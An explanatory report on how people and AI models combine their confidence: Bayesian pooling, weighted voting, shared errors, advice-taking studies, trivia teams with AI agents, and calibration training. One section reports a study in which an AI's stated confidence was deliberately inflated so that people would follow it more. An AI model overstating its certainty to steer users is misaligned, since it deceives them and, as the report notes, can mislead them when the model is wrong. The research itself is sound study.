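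Neither result refutes the conjecture. The judges might have been even more overconfident without scores or incentives, and the debate experiment had no group without feedback. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) presented debate between AI systems as the main research agenda and included feedback for human judges on questions with known answers, but reported no comparison between judges with and without this training.

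## How should a person's confidence and a model's be combined?

When a person and a model both give accurate probabilities, and base them on separate evidence, the best way to combine the two is to multiply. For each answer option, multiply the person's probability by the model's, then divide every product by the total so that the results add up to 100%. If the person gives option *k* the probability *p*ₖ and the model gives it *q*ₖ, the combined probability is

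$$r_k = \frac{p_k\,q_k}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}$$

The reader of *The Soul Eaters* leaned towards B, while the assistant's replies pointed to C. Her skimming alone might justify probabilities of 20%, 45%, 25% and 10% for options A to D, and the assistant's replies alone might justify 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option gives 0.02, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total, 0.27, gives 56% for C and 33% for B, so she should choose C.

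This follows from Bayes' theorem. If all four options start out equally likely, her evidence favours B over C by 45 to 25, and the assistant's favours C over B by 60 to 20. If the two sets of evidence are independent given the correct answer, these ratios multiply, and C leads B by 5 to 3.

The assumption of equal starting chances matters on QuALITY, where the wording of the options contains clues. If the wording alone makes C 40% likely and each other option 20% likely, a reader and a model with no other evidence will both give C 40%. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling raises this to 57%, although both rely on the same clues. Dividing each product by the option's starting probability before rescaling brings C back to 40%.

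### Following the more confident party

With only two options, it is easier to work with odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% is odds of 4 and 60% is odds of 1.5. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the person and the model give to the same option, the combined probability *r* satisfies

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

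The person's and the model's log-odds add. If a person who is 60% confident and a model that is 80% confident agree, their combined odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If they disagree, their log-odds have opposite signs and the larger one determines the sign of the sum, so the pair should follow whichever is more confident.

The shortcut also works with four options if each party spreads its remaining probability equally over the other three and both are above 25%. It can fail when they have a strong second choice. If the person gives A 45%, B 40%, C 10% and D 5%, and the model gives A 5%, B 40%, C 50% and D 5%, the combined probability of B is 68%, even though neither would have picked it. Most experiments collect only a single confidence rating, which doesn't show whether there was a strong second choice.

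When people share a goal but differ in ability, the best voting rule is a weighted majority in which each person's vote counts in proportion to the log-odds that they are right. This result goes back to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (1998), Sapir also credits a 1984 paper by Shapley and Grofman.

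Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof that the weighted vote makes the fewest errors. Once everyone has voted, either those who chose A are all right and those who chose B are all wrong, or the reverse. If the voters are independent, the probability of each case is a product of the individual chances of being right or wrong. Choosing the likelier case minimizes errors, and taking logarithms of the two products turns that choice into the weighted vote. The proof requires known abilities and two options that are equally likely in advance. It also works if each voter's chance of being right changes from question to question, so accurate confidence in a particular answer can replace a fixed ability.

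Under these weights, one person who is right 95% of the time should overrule three who are right 70% of the time, but not four. Sapir studied how often one member should overrule all the others in groups where most members are only moderately better than chance and a few are very good (their log-odds of being right follow an exponential distribution). The best member should decide alone in 75% of three-person groups, 50% of four-person groups and under 4% of nine-person groups.

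Nobody knows these abilities exactly, and estimating them from a short record is risky. Someone who has answered ten out of ten questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This keeps every weight finite, but a group using it can't take full advantage of one outstanding member.

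### When does better calibration raise the score?

In a hypothetical example, a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. A reader working alone is right on 95% of one half of the questions and 55% of the other half, so she averages 75%. She knows the model's accuracy and always follows whichever of the two has the higher stated confidence, so her score with the model depends on the confidence she states in her own answers.

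| Reader's stated confidence | Calibration error | Whom she follows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 55% | 0 | herself on the first half, the model on the second | 87.5% |
| 99% and 85% | 17 points | always herself | 75% |
| 75% throughout | 0 | always the model | 80% |

In the second row, the reader is much like Cora in the earlier example, and training that corrected her scale would add 12.5 points. In the third row, she is like Ada, already calibrated but unable to identify the questions on which she is better than the model.

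A reader who always said she was 90% confident would also gain from training, since she would stop favoring her own answers over the model's and her accuracy would rise from 75% to 80%. But she could reach 80% by copying the model every time, without stating her confidence. If the aim is to beat the model, calibration training helps only if a reader's confidence already discriminates between her right and wrong answers, or if the training also creates that discrimination.

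Even when the reader's confidence distinguishes her stronger answers from her weaker ones, many calibration errors are harmless. If she said 85% and 65%, she would be off by ten points on every question and still score 87.5%, because one rating stays above the model's 80% and the other stays below it. Her score falls only when an error moves her rating to the wrong side of the model's accuracy. For the same reason, she needs to judge the model's accuracy well. If she rated herself perfectly but believed the model was right 97% of the time, she would always defer to it and score 80%.

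The example also overstates how well people can tell when they are right. This reader's AUC is 0.77. If she were right on 85% of one half of the questions and 65% of the other, her average would still be 75%, but her AUC would fall to 0.63. Choosing the more confident answer, hers or the model's, would then score at most 82.5%, only 2.5 points above the model alone. An experiment would need many hundreds of questions to detect a gain that small.

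### Comparing two people's confidence

Following the more confident party works only if 80% confidence means the same thing for both. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when this may not be true, using 29 pairs of men. In each trial, the men saw two brief displays of striped patches and said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. They first answered separately and rated their confidence. If they disagreed, one of them made the joint decision.

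Bang and colleagues compared these joint decisions with a simple algorithm that always took the more confident man's answer. The algorithm outperformed the stronger man alone when the weaker man's sensitivity to contrast was more than about 60% of the stronger man's, and did worse than him when the gap was larger. Real pairs did about as well as the algorithm when the two men were similarly sensitive, and better than it when they were not. They tended to follow the partner whose confidence better separated his right answers from his wrong ones, so they had apparently learned something about whose confidence to believe.

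Before running the algorithm, the researchers rescaled the ratings to remove differences in how the men used the scale. Compared with using raw ratings, this helped slightly in well-matched pairs and hurt slightly in badly matched ones. The harm makes sense because a better observer should be more confident on average, and rescaling removes this information. Proper recalibration requires a record of how often each person is right.

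### The value of a model that knows when it is wrong

The same logic applies to the model's confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) work out how much a person can gain from a model whose confidence varies from answer to answer. The person should keep their own answer until the model's confidence reaches a switch point, where the model's chance of being right equals their own, and should follow the model above it. For a person with accuracy *c* and the same confidence on every question, the final accuracy is

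$$c\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(t) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(t+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(t)\bigr], \qquad t = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here *θ* is the model's accuracy, logit means log-odds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model's discrimination, *d*, is the gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. The first term covers the questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the correct answers they accept from the model.

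Li and Steyvers then tested 110 people on 100 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and chose which of four colours was the most common. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. The table's last column shows the formula's result for each group's starting accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
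|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

One AI was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It helped people as much as the best 66%-accurate AI and more than the other three. People also came close to the score the formula predicts, but this is less impressive than it looks because the formula ignores any variation in a person's own confidence. People who knew which of their answers were good could have scored higher. People also had constant feedback and a numerical confidence rating for every answer, which someone reading a chat assistant's prose usually doesn't have.

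Li and Steyvers point out that simple statistical rescaling can often fix a model's calibration afterwards. A researcher who knows that a person's "99%" answers are right 95% of the time can likewise correct that person's ratings without training anyone. This is enough when a computer counts the votes or software decides which questions go to a person, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose an answer in the middle of a conversation.

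### The 2022 vote, worked through

Bowman and colleagues used the multiplication rule to pool the answers of the four people who had questioned the assistant separately. If a participant chose an option at 60% confidence, the researchers assigned it a probability of 0.60 and each of the other three options 0.13. An option's score was the product of the four participants' probabilities for it, and the option with the highest score became the pooled answer. Someone who chose the minimum confidence of 25% had no influence, because they gave every option the same probability. The researchers entered "certain" as 99%, because a single participant at 100% would have given every other option a score of zero.

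If three people choose A with 42% confidence and a fourth chooses B with 99% confidence, each of the three gives B a probability of about 0.193, and the fourth gives A about 0.0033.

| | Three at 42% for A, one at 99% for B | Three at 42% for A, one at 70% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.42³ × 0.0033 = 0.00025 | 0.42³ × 0.10 = 0.0074 |
| Score of B | 0.193³ × 0.99 = 0.0072 | 0.193³ × 0.70 = 0.0051 |
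| Winner | B, with 96% | A, with 53% |

If the fourth person is right only 70% of the time when they claim to be certain, calibration training would shift the decision to the other three. If they are right 99% of the time, the vote should go to B, and a simple majority would ignore the group's best evidence.

The correction has to be fairly large, because B wins until the fourth person's confidence falls below about 77%. Participants could choose only 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so the fourth person would have had to move down two levels, from 100% to 60%, to change the result.

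### Shared errors

Multiplying probabilities quickly makes a group very confident. If four people choose the same option at 80% each, the pooled probability is over 99.9%. Yet in the 2022 vote on QuALITY, the answers that reached the maximum of 99% were right only 88% of the time.

Most of this gap is more likely to come from participants missing the same questions than from individual overconfidence, because the assisted participants' average confidence was within about two points of their accuracy. If four people were each right 77% of the time, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, choosing their most popular answer would be right about 93% of the time. The actual vote was right 86% of the time, even though it also used the participants' confidence ratings.

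The experiment shows that people tended to make the same errors, but not that consulting the same assistant made this worse. Pooling answers helped people working alone even less than it helped people with the assistant. By the same calculation, a vote among four independent people with 48.6% accuracy would be about 62% accurate, but the actual vote was 50% accurate. Rushed readers probably fell for the same tempting options, since QuALITY's writers had an incentive to fool them.

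Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why adding people can't solve the problem. In the classical theory of voting, which dates to Condorcet (1785), a large enough group of independent voters who are better than chance is almost certain to be right. But jurors all hear the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair will mislead a thousand jurors as easily as twelve. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

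Suppose a model's account of a story points to the right answer to a two-option question 90% of the time, and each reader interprets the account correctly 85% of the time. One reader relying on the account will be right 78% of the time, a majority vote of three readers will be right about 85% of the time, and adding more readers can't raise accuracy above 90%. Bowman and colleagues' participants could search the story themselves and asked the assistant different questions, so this example doesn't quite describe their situation. The more they relied on the assistant's replies, the better it would fit.

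How to pool the probabilities also depends on how much evidence people share. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that multiplying suits opinions based on private information, while a geometric average suits opinions based on shared information. With four people, the geometric average takes the fourth root of each product before rescaling. Four people at 80% then stay at 80%, which is appropriate if they have all read the same evidence in the same way, because none of them adds new information. For most groups, the right probability lies somewhere between the results of the two methods.

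Taking the fourth root never changes which option comes first, so if everyone shares evidence equally, multiplying exaggerates the group's confidence but picks the same winner. Unequal sharing is worse because it can change the winner. Suppose three people choose A at 60% only because the same model told them to, and a fourth, who found the passage in the story, chooses B at 80%. If all four are counted as independent votes, A wins with 87%. If the three are counted as one source, B wins with 65%. Calibration training would not prevent this mistake, because all four people may already have stated their confidence accurately.

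The same double counting can happen with only one person. On a two-option question, a reader at 60% who learns that an independent model favours the same answer at 80% should move to 86%. If software then combines her 86% with the model's 80%, it gets 96%, because it has counted the model's opinion twice. Anyone combining the two by formula has to record the person's confidence before the person sees the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues recorded it only afterwards, so their participants' ratings can't simply go into the formula alongside the model's probabilities.

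### How different do the mistakes need to be?

Estimating how closely the errors match is better than assuming they are independent. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this for image recognition in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs, which 145 people and five neural networks then sorted into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs and estimated the correlation between the two parties' underlying judgments.

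In the condition for which they report detailed results, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network therefore had more to offer each other than two people did. In their theory, when two parties are equally good and have correlation *ρ*, combining them multiplies the strength of the signal (how far the right answer stands out from the noise) by

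$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Two fully independent parties would gain 41%. At a correlation of 0.4 the gain is 20%, and at 0.7 it is only 8%.

Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity more strictly than earlier sections do, requiring a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Pairs met this standard only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy, though either could be the less accurate partner. A pair that fails this test can still do better than either of its members alone.

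Beating both members is easier, but it has a limit too. Under the same theory, at a correlation of 0.4, a partner whose signal is 40% as strong as the other's adds nothing even to an ideal combination, because the weaker partner's judgment is then a noisier copy of the stronger one's. At a correlation of 0.7, the same happens at 70%. These correlations come from photographs, and people and language models reading the same story may well share more of their mistakes, or fewer. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and estimates the correlation from data.

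The photograph experiment also gives an idea of how much people's confidence ratings help. When the combination already used the networks' confidence and corrected for each party's typical errors, adding the human ratings raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. When it did neither, the ratings added about 1 to 5 points, with the largest gain on the noisiest images. The gains came from how well the three confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones. People did not have to be well calibrated, because the statistical model learned from the data how their ratings related to the answers. A person deciding alone would have to correct for any miscalibration themselves.

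## How do people weight a model's advice when left to themselves?

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before language models existed, mostly through judge-advisor experiments. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. No one trains the judge or tells them how much to trust the advisor.

When the answers are numbers, the size of the revision shows how much weight the judge gave the advice. If *i* is the judge's initial answer, *a* the advice and *f* the final answer, then

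$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{f-i}{a-i}$$

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a judge who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser who says 1830. Suppose the judge settles on 1885. The judge has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge's error falls from 36 years to 16. Going halfway would have been almost exactly right, because the judge and the adviser had erred in opposite directions by similar amounts.

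Multiple-choice questions have no answers halfway between the options, so a judge who disagrees with the adviser normally either adopts the advice (a weight of 1) or keeps the first answer (a weight of 0). Multiple-choice studies therefore report the switch fraction, which is the average of these weights. This measure misses partial influence. If a reader's confidence in B drops from 80% to 55% when she sees that the model's answer is C, the advice has influenced her, but she counts as not having switched. Asking for confidence before and after the advice would reveal the change.

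### Why do people underuse advice?

In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events and then saw estimates by other students. They could earn a small bonus for each accurate final answer. Their average weight on advice was 0.27, although the advisers were slightly more accurate. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advisers described in neutral terms, 32% towards those who sounded bad, and 48% towards those who sounded good.

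These averages can hide very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick (2009) note in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* that people tend either to choose between their own estimate and the adviser's or to average the two. An average weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times out of ten and adopts it the other three. In Yaniv's data, 58% of the weights were about 0.3 or lower and 22% were about 0.7 or higher.

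Yaniv's students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting advice. The advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and raising every weight by 0.17, the average shortfall, would have cut it by only another 3 to 6%. Averaging doesn't require precise weights, because any middling weight cancels some of the error when two people err in opposite directions. On a multiple-choice question, however, a reader who moves most of the way from B towards C but doesn't switch gets no credit if C is right.

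Yaniv explains the discounting by saying that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. In his first experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable ones 0.33. This fits his explanation, since people who know more can recall more support for their own answer, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they need advice less. The other main explanation is that people have an inflated view of their own judgment compared with other people's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment that compared this explanation with Yaniv's and found neither adequate. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases.

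*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that the habit may also be sensible outside the laboratory, where being too trusting can have very bad results, even if participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice.

If people discount advice partly because they already have an answer of their own, the judge-advisor design may cause some of the discounting, since it asks people to answer before they see the advice. Yet researchers studying human-model teams need that first answer to measure how people weight advice. Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY participants never had to commit to an answer before consulting the assistant, so they may have been more open to its replies than people in a judge-advisor experiment would be.

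Consulting several advisers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe earlier results in which people gave other opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. If people treat models the same way, consulting more models would add little to the advice's total influence on their answers, even if the models' errors were independent.

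### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people trust machines less than they trust other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants stake their bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore used the judge-advisor design and found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from another person.

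Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also fairly willing to use the model when they hadn't seen it perform. The studies made different comparisons as well, and a person can trust an algorithm more than a stranger but less than themselves. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment, and that professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than laypeople did.

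Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that advisers in general may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so losing trust after a mistake is not unique to machines. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people seemed to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a model's. Readers who learn the correct answer after every question, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did, are in the situation that tends to produce aversion. Most people who ask a chat assistant a question never find out whether its answer was right, so appreciation may be more common in everyday use.

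### Trivia teams with AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who had repeated chances to see models fail and something to lose by trusting them. They ran 24 matches of a trivia game with 16 AI agents and 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team had two agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames, so they had to judge them by how they played.

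Tossup questions tested delegation, in which a team lets an agent act without first seeing its answer. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt the question and answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut it out of the question. To prevent wrong interruptions by an agent, a team could mute it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions, but each of these is a tossup answer recorded with whether the agents were muted. Teams muted an agent about 150 times.

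In one match, the question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the agent.

Muting usually helped the teams, although it looks like algorithm aversion. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their agents always active, and that teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Muting was partly justified because 29.4% of the agents' tossup answers were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. Teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. These estimates are rough, because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if an agent had not interrupted first.

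#### Adopting an agent's answer

The other kind of question, the bonus, followed the judge-advisor design. The humans first agreed on an answer, then saw each agent's answer with its confidence and an explanation, and then gave the team's final answer. This produced 1,440 adoption decisions.

The humans' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, an agent picked at random was right 59.2% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time. Always picking the right agent whenever either was right would have scored only 77.5%, so the teams achieved clear complementarity. Their lead is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the question writers deliberately exploited the different weaknesses of people and models.

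Teams rarely made mistakes when choosing between answers. When they started with a wrong answer and an agent offered the right one, they kept their own 3.7% of the time. When they started with a right answer, they switched to an agent's wrong one 1.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the more common error. But by a rough calculation from their percentages, the comparison rests on about 20 missed corrections and 9 abandoned right answers. The 1.5% figure also includes many easy decisions in which an agent supported the team's right answer. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time.

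These rates are so low partly because, in about half of all cases, the humans had no first answer or little confidence in it, and they then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. Trivia players usually know when they can't remember a name, and they may recognise it when someone else says it. A reader choosing among four plausible interpretations of a story has neither advantage, so these results are weak evidence that QuALITY readers would use advice equally well.

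Good teams may have little to gain from weighting advice better. Teams kept 98.0% of their own right answers and adopted 94.4% of the right answers that only an agent had. Keeping and adopting all of them would have raised their score by only about three points.

#### When an agent agrees with a wrong answer

Teams did much worse when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other offered the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 60.7% of these cases (the paper's introduction says 57.6%). Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

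But a team with no such bias might do the same. The questions had no fixed options, so two parties would seldom give the same wrong answer by chance, which makes their agreement good evidence that the answer is right. The 60.7% covers only cases in which that evidence was misleading. To show bias, we would also need to know how often the agreed answer was right when the other agent disagreed. The misleading cases were also fairly rare. If the 60.7% and the 3.7% use the same definition, such cases made up at most about 6% of those in which an agent could have corrected the team.

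#### Stated confidence was a poor guide

An experienced trivia player who co-wrote the paper watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams chose their answers. The table covers decisions in which teams revised their answer with an agent's help.

| Reason for choosing an answer | Share of decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
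| An agent's explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| An agent's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| No clear reason | 1.5% | 31.2% |

The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because the 100% in the first row is hard to reconcile with the finding that two agreeing agents sometimes misled teams. The 2.2% for confidence is also imprecise, since it represents only about 10 of the roughly 450 times teams changed their answer. Still, Gor and colleagues report more generally that when humans and agents disagreed, using the agents' confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance.

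One reason for this is that different people built the agents in different ways, so higher confidence from one agent did not necessarily mean its answer was more likely to be right. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and Magicarp correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its own first answer, nitrogen.

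Teams also seemed to learn which agents to believe. When the agents disagreed, the share of cases that teams answered correctly rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the rounds. The question themes also changed between rounds, so some of this improvement may not have come from learning.

### When overstating a model's confidence helps

If people discount a model's advice, one way to compensate is to exaggerate the model's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four two-option tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the city in a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online comments and guessing someone's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was presented as an AI's but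 was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, which participants knew, and was fairly well calibrated.

In the first round of data, people moved their marker only about half the time, even counting small changes in confidence. The advice raised their accuracy on every task, but only to between 73.6% and 77.1%, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it.

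Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would make people's predicted final answers most accurate, without altering which option the advice favoured. The best version made the advice look more confident, so that even weak advice appeared well away from the middle of the scale.

In a test of this, new participants saw either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it added 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Across the American and British experiments combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

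When a reader gives a model's advice too little weight, overstated confidence can cancel the error. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of A, and an independent, well-calibrated model gives B a probability of 80%. If she adds the log-odds correctly, B is 63% likely. If she counts only half of the model's log-odds, she treats its 80% as 67% and wrongly keeps A. Now suppose the model's stated confidence is 94% instead. Half of those log-odds is about equal to the full log-odds of 80%, so she switches to B, as she would have if she had given the calibrated 80% full weight.

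The experiment doesn't prove that people discount confidence in exactly this way, because the advice was more accurate than most participants and almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. This simpler explanation fits the results, since the gains were largest for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. The same exaggeration could easily do harm if the model were less accurate than its user.

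Participants also received no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the advice was overconfident. Over a longer period they probably would, and Yaniv and Kleinberger's work suggests that the lost reputation would be hard to regain. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. For calibration training, their result suggests that well-calibrated numbers are not enough, because people can still give them too little weight.

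### Overestimating the result

People can also put too much faith in a model. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had participants answer 20 logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Participants had to send it at least one message per question, but didn't have to answer on their own first. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

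All 246 people in the first study used ChatGPT. The second study, with 452 people, added a group without ChatGPT and offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Second study, without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

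ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half questions, but teams still scored slightly below the 13.7 that ChatGPT averaged alone. Fernandes and colleagues emphasise that people using AI overestimate their performance. In the second study, people without AI overestimated theirs by just as much, so that study gives no reason to think ChatGPT made the problem worse. People's confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones about equally poorly with and without ChatGPT.

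But the reasons for the overestimate may differ. In the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have answered 17.7 questions correctly, about four too many. By their own descriptions, 59% had relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply. For them, estimating their own score largely meant estimating ChatGPT's. Practice at judging their unaided answers would not correct that mistake. Familiarity with AI didn't seem to correct it either, since people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

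Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY participants were much better calibrated when they used their assistant. The ChatGPT study differed in its tasks, participants and feedback. Its participants had to estimate their scores without having seen whether any of their answers were right.

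## Can people be trained to state accurate confidence?

Training can bring people's stated confidence closer to their accuracy, sometimes after a single round of feedback. Most of the gain seems to come from people becoming less confident in all their answers. There is less evidence that training helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which they need to do when deciding whether to overrule a model.

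### The study behind the conjecture

Bowman and colleagues cited *Training for calibration*, by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), for their conjecture. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 24 people in sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. Participants answered each question and gave the probability that their answer was right. After every session, the researchers showed each person how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. In the longer of two experiments, which had 11 sessions, the researchers never told participants which answers were correct.

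Participants in the longer experiment improved a lot, but almost all of the gain came right after the first round of feedback. The second experiment, with only three sessions, showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well enough without any training. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

Such a sudden gain suggests that people learned a simple correction. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) similarly suggest that the trainees learned to adjust the numbers they reported.

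Some of the benefit may have lasted. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trainees three to twelve months later on 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence.

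| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Answers given as certain | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Accuracy when certain | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group's calibration error, the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was less than half the untrained group's. All eight researchers overcorrected and were underconfident, so they did no better than the untrained group. The trainees were more accurate when they claimed certainty, but this doesn't prove better discrimination, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Anyone who claims certainty only for their best answers will be right more often when they claim it.

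This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training. The untrained people came from a state employment office, so the groups may have differed from the start, and only the trainees and researchers were told to be as well calibrated as possible. Two years later, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), Lichtenstein herself wrote with Kadane that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

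### Feedback and second thoughts

The most direct way to train people to state accurate confidence is to show them a table that compares their confidence with their accuracy. The invented example below covers one person's answers to 200 two-option questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 19 | 63% |
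| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% |

Her average confidence is 75% and her accuracy is 69%. She can correct most of her miscalibration by memorising the last column, saying 85% when she feels certain and 60% when she feels she is guessing. She can learn this from one table, which may be why the 1980 trainees improved so quickly. But her answers stay in almost the same order when ranked by confidence, so her AUC barely changes.

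The method also needs a lot of answers. The 85% in the bottom row comes from only 40 questions, so her true accuracy when certain could easily be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

Stating confidence without feedback may do little to improve calibration. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people who predicted their own memory performance and received feedback became better calibrated, while making predictions alone did not significantly reduce bias. People who both made predictions and received feedback also made better decisions about when to set reminders. This is encouraging for human-model teams, because choosing between one's memory and a reminder is a bit like choosing between one's own reading and a model's advice.

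Another method is to ask people why they might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues asked participants to list reasons for and against both options before choosing an answer and rating their confidence. They suspected that people usually look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. A QuALITY reader who leans towards B might note that she has read only the opening pages, or that another option fits the same scene. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called this approach moderately successful, though later attempts to get people to consider alternatives to their best guess have had mixed results.

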